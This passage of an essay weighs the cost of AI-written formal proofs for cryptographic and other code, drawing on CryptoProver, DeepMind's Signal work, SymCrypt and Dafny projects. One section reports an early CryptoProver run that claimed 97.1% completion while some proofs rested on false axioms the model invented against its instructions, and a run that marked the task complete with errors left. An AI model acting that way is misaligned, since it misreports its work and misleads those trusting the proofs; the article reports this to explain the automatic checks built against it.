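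That comes to about half a working day of proof work for every line of C. A company could justify that much work for a kernel that many others would rely on for decades, but not for its accounting software. These figures are historical, since people wrote the whole proof by hand.

### What half a day and $500 paid for

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI system CryptoProver verified curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for the arithmetic behind a common kind of encryption. This took half a day and cost under $500. The earlier verification of the library in Verus, run by the Beneficial AI Foundation, took three specialists five months. The foundation lists Signal and Tor among the library's users. Inc. Russia wrongly reports that the tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal. A proof about this arithmetic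 doesn't cover that protocol, the rules by which two phones agree on keys and keep changing them.

People gave CryptoProver the contracts for the library's public functions, a set of trusted definitions and arithmetic facts, 48 axioms, and the order in which to prove the modules. Claude Fable 5 then wrote all the remaining specifications and proofs, which took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99. Sun and colleagues say the 11.4 hours aren't directly comparable with the five months, which are calendar time, not hours worked.

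The figure also leaves out the cost of developing the system on the same library. An early version ran for 52 hours, cost $1,452 and reported that it had finished 97.1% of the proofs. An audit found that 11 of them rested on axioms the model had invented, 10 of which were false. Five more caused proofs in other modules to fail. The prompt had forbidden both, but only as an instruction to the model. CryptoProver now runs eight automatic checks, including ones that reject new axioms and altered contracts.

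These checks may even have saved money. Without them and the rest of the system, the same model stopped after 7.4 hours and $1,117 and marked the task complete with seven errors left. Each figure comes from a single run, though, and Sun and colleagues present their results as proof that the task can be done, not as an average.

### The Signal protocol itself

Google DeepMind verified the core of Signal's protocol in November 2026. Agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to prove that the protocol's main cryptographic protections hold in the compiled machine instructions (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*). One of these protections keeps earlier messages secret after someone has stolen a key. Libnanews' *Signal* gives a total of about 6.5 million lines, perhaps because it counts more than the proofs about Signal.

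ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the project took four weeks and that human experts reviewed every specification. The agents marked 1% of the code for a second look by a person. To test the method, the researchers put two old bugs back into the code, and the system proved in both cases that the code was insecure.

The proof represents the low-level cryptographic operations by contracts and assumes that the operations satisfy them. These operations presumably include curve arithmetic like that in curve25519-dalek. The two results therefore cover different layers of the app, and nobody has combined them into one proof.

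DeepMind hasn't disclosed what the four-week project cost, and Signal's own earlier verification work helped to speed it up, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*.

### A few dollars per line

In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), Microsoft researchers Ho, Fournet and colleagues verified 16,680 lines of Rust for SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows, at an average cost of a few dollars per line. A tool called Aeneas translated the Rust into Lean functions without mutation, and agents wrote about 125,000 lines of proof. At three dollars per line of Rust, the total would be about $50,000, not counting the experts who designed the method and reviewed the specifications.

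The first part of the work, one layer of an algorithm for agreeing on secret keys, took about six months. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week to formalize, write and verify another entire algorithm, and people needed a few days to review it. The team had also improved its tools and built libraries of reusable proofs, so AI doesn't account for the whole speedup.

Other projects report smaller time savings. According to Lean, a proof about Move's borrow checker took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. That is about four times faster, but the typical engineer at Anthropic now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If both figures held generally, teams that prove their code correct would be falling further behind teams that don't. The work on SymCrypt suggests the opposite for cryptography. None of these projects measured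 the speed of programming and proving side by side, so it is still unknown whether AI is widening or narrowing the gap.

### Thirty-seven algorithms in Dafny

Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) describe a larger collection of cases in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*. They used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to verify 37 published algorithms, mostly about graphs, in 74,539 lines of Dafny with over 2,300 lemmas. A person approved each algorithm's description and contract, which the agent couldn't change without permission. The agent wrote the invariants and tested them on random inputs before trying to prove them.

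Nineteen of the algorithms took about a day or less to go from the first specification to a complete proof. Another 13 took between 30 and 123 days, including weeks when work stopped until the researchers found a better technique. Elapsed time is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. One of the shortest programs, which finds the connected parts of a graph in 274 lines, took 55 days, while a 3,285-line proof of Edmonds' blossom algorithm, which pairs up as many points in a graph as possible, took one day. People only chose the blossom problem and watched, although the agent could draw on an existing proof in Isabelle.

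Wesselink and colleagues didn't compare their method with verification by people alone. The algorithms are also famous, so the models' training data probably covered them.

### Running the checker

The 37 finished proofs take about 20 minutes to check on six cores of a desktop computer. The researchers found that getting the proofs into a form the solver can handle was often more trouble than the mathematics.

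One algorithm finds the steps that a program must pass through to reach a given point. Its main method had 644 proof obligations, and 36 of them timed out because the solver had the full definition of every condition in the contract and the invariants, and kept deriving facts irrelevant to the obligation it was proving. The agent then hid the definitions, so that the method used only the names of the conditions. Where the method needed a fact, it called a lemma that revealed the one or two definitions behind that fact. This reduced the obligations to 271, removed all the timeouts and cut the solver's work by 93%.

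Having the solver check each assertion separately is a simpler remedy. It cut the solver's work on one program by 95%, but on another the solver ran out of memory.

A team that doesn't want to rely on Z3 can have a solver output a proof for a small verified program to check. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) did this for 3,726 of the queries that Verus sends to its solver, and it took about as long as the original verification. A team could remove the solver from its trusted base by roughly doubling its checking time.

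### Does verified code run more slowly?

Tools like Verus and Dafny remove proofs before the program runs, so the proofs add no run-time overhead. Verified programs can still be slow, as many of AxDafny's contest solutions were.

SymCrypt's researchers avoided much of this by optimizing ordinary Rust and proving the optimized version. Their code for SHA-3, which computes short fingerprints of data, runs 8% faster than the C version. Their code for the older SHA-2 runs about 40% slower in its main form, because the C version uses special processor instructions. Another verified library exchanged keys up to three times as fast as SymCrypt's C code, and a third took 6 to 12 times as long as SymCrypt's Rust code on a common encryption method. The range is so wide that optimization effort must matter more to speed than verification does.

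### When the code or the prover changes

A proof needs upkeep even if nobody changes the program. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes memory-copying routines that Ochem had proved in SPARK seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but the newest prover searched for proofs differently and no longer found them all. He expected the repair to take several days and kept putting it off. In 2026, he gave the job to an agent, which finished in about an hour with a few hints. It then simplified the proofs, which allowed the time limit for each check to drop from 600 seconds to 120. The agent spent most of the hour running the prover, which Ochem thinks is much cheaper than running a large model.

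Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools. This is also one small example, and a favorable one, because his old code already contained assertions about why it was correct. Still, an agent is well suited to such repairs because the contracts stay the same and the prover reports exactly which steps fail.

Changes to the program are harder. When seL4's developers added a call that combined several existing ones, writing it took a day and adjusting the proof took up to a week. If every change takes several times as long to prove as to write, a team will make fewer of them. Inc. Russia reports that Apple, which has verified a cryptographic library, updates it cautiously for this reason. Ho and colleagues say that agents have taken over much of the tedious work of repairing proofs after changes to the code or the tools, but they give no figures for how much work this saves.

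Agents can also move a whole proof to another system. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes a six-week port of the verified C compiler CompCert from Rocq to Lean. This weakens the objection that a team that chooses an unusual proof system may never be able to leave it.

Machine-written proofs may be hard for people to maintain. SymCrypt's proofs are wordier than human ones, though CryptoProver's were about half as long as the human version. Sun and colleagues and Wesselink and colleagues leave open how well such proofs will keep working as programs change. If agents do all the repairs, readability may hardly matter, but the team then depends on having an agent that can do them.

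### The lines that people still read

People still have to read the specification, along with the statements of the main theorems. For SymCrypt, the core specifications are much shorter than the code:

| Part of SymCrypt | Lines of Rust | Lines of core specification | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 (fingerprints of data) | 1,741 | 140 | 10,823 |
| ML-KEM (agreeing on keys) | 2,349 | 308 | 25,389 |
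| ML-DSA (digital signatures) | 3,352 | 500 | 35,006 |
| HPKE (encryption built from other parts) | 1,082 | 502 | 6,116 |
| All verified parts | 16,680 | 2,827 | 124,777 |

The researchers' specifications follow the structure of the published standards, line by line where possible, so a reviewer can compare them side by side. HPKE gains least, probably because it mostly connects other algorithms, so a specification can omit little detail. Djinnlang's specifications were about as long as the code, so cryptography may be an unusually good case.

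Signal's proof requires more reading because it rests on about 26,000 lines that describe the protocol's goals and the machine's behavior. The reviewer would have to be an expert and, at 200 lines an hour, would need 130 hours.

Skipping review of the specifications and proofs is risky. Cryspen, which makes the verified cryptographic library libcrux, said in February 2026 that nobody had found bugs in its verified code. In response, Symbolic Software (2026), which was in an open dispute with Cryspen, identified two bugs in the mathematical specification and one in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete.

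### Does cheap generation excuse a wordy language?

Ronacher and jasisz both think wordiness matters much less when a model writes the code. Ronacher adds that people might even want more code if it makes a review less ambiguous.

They are right about the typing, but a model also has to read the text each time it works on that part of the program. SymCrypt has about seven lines of proof for each line of Rust. A context window of 264,000 tokens was enough for most of the proofs, but some hard ones needed a million. Long sessions can also make a model less reliable. Every invented axiom that Sun and colleagues traced came from a long session. In fresh sessions, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 claims for $45.

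The extra text does less harm if it is kept apart from the code. SymCrypt's proofs are in a separate folder, so an agent fixing a small bug in the Rust code can ignore them until it checks the result. Effects and types belong in the code, but they are short. The main kind of wordiness a language for AI should avoid is therefore proof text in the middle of a program.

Existing libraries are harder to replace than Ronacher's ported Ethernet driver suggests, at least for code that has to be correct. An agent can port an encryption library in an afternoon, but the port then needs its own proof, tests and security review. CryptoProver left the library's executable code unchanged. Ho and colleagues chose to verify Rust as programmers write it partly because engineers distrusted the C and assembly code that earlier verification tools had generated, and worried that they couldn't maintain it. Even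 moving from C to Rust caused trouble with builds, security updates and government certification, and a new language would presumably cause more.

### Who pays for proofs

Proofs are most clearly worth their cost in cryptography, where the code is short, public standards describe what it should do, and a single mistake can expose millions of people. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports that test versions of Windows already use the verified code for ML-KEM and SHA-3. Firefox, WireGuard and many Amazon services use other verified libraries. Kernels and policy engines are also small compared with the systems that depend on them, and a fault in one can defeat every other safeguard. People paid to verify the seL4 kernel and Amazon's authorization engine even when experts had to write the proofs.

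The competition argument is weakest for this kind of software. Microsoft has published SymCrypt's proofs, and DeepMind is releasing its specification and proofs for Signal, so one organization can do the verification and others can reuse it. A rival gains little by skipping checks on a library when it can get an already verified version for free.

Most business software lacks these advantages. It changes often, its requirements are vague, and it may serve only one company. Metz points out that software is much messier than mathematics. Inc. Russia reports that large technology companies are still cautious because of the cost and time. In The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*, Swarat Chaudhuri, who co-wrote DeepMind's announcement, says there is "a long distance to go" before the method works for all software.

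A company can still verify just the small part where a fault would do the most damage. Nobody has shown that SymCrypt's price of three dollars a line carries over to other code, but if it did, proving a 100-line version of `settle`, the payment function from the first section, would cost about $300. Proving a million-line accounting system around it would cost $3 million, and somebody would first have to write down everything the system is supposed to do.
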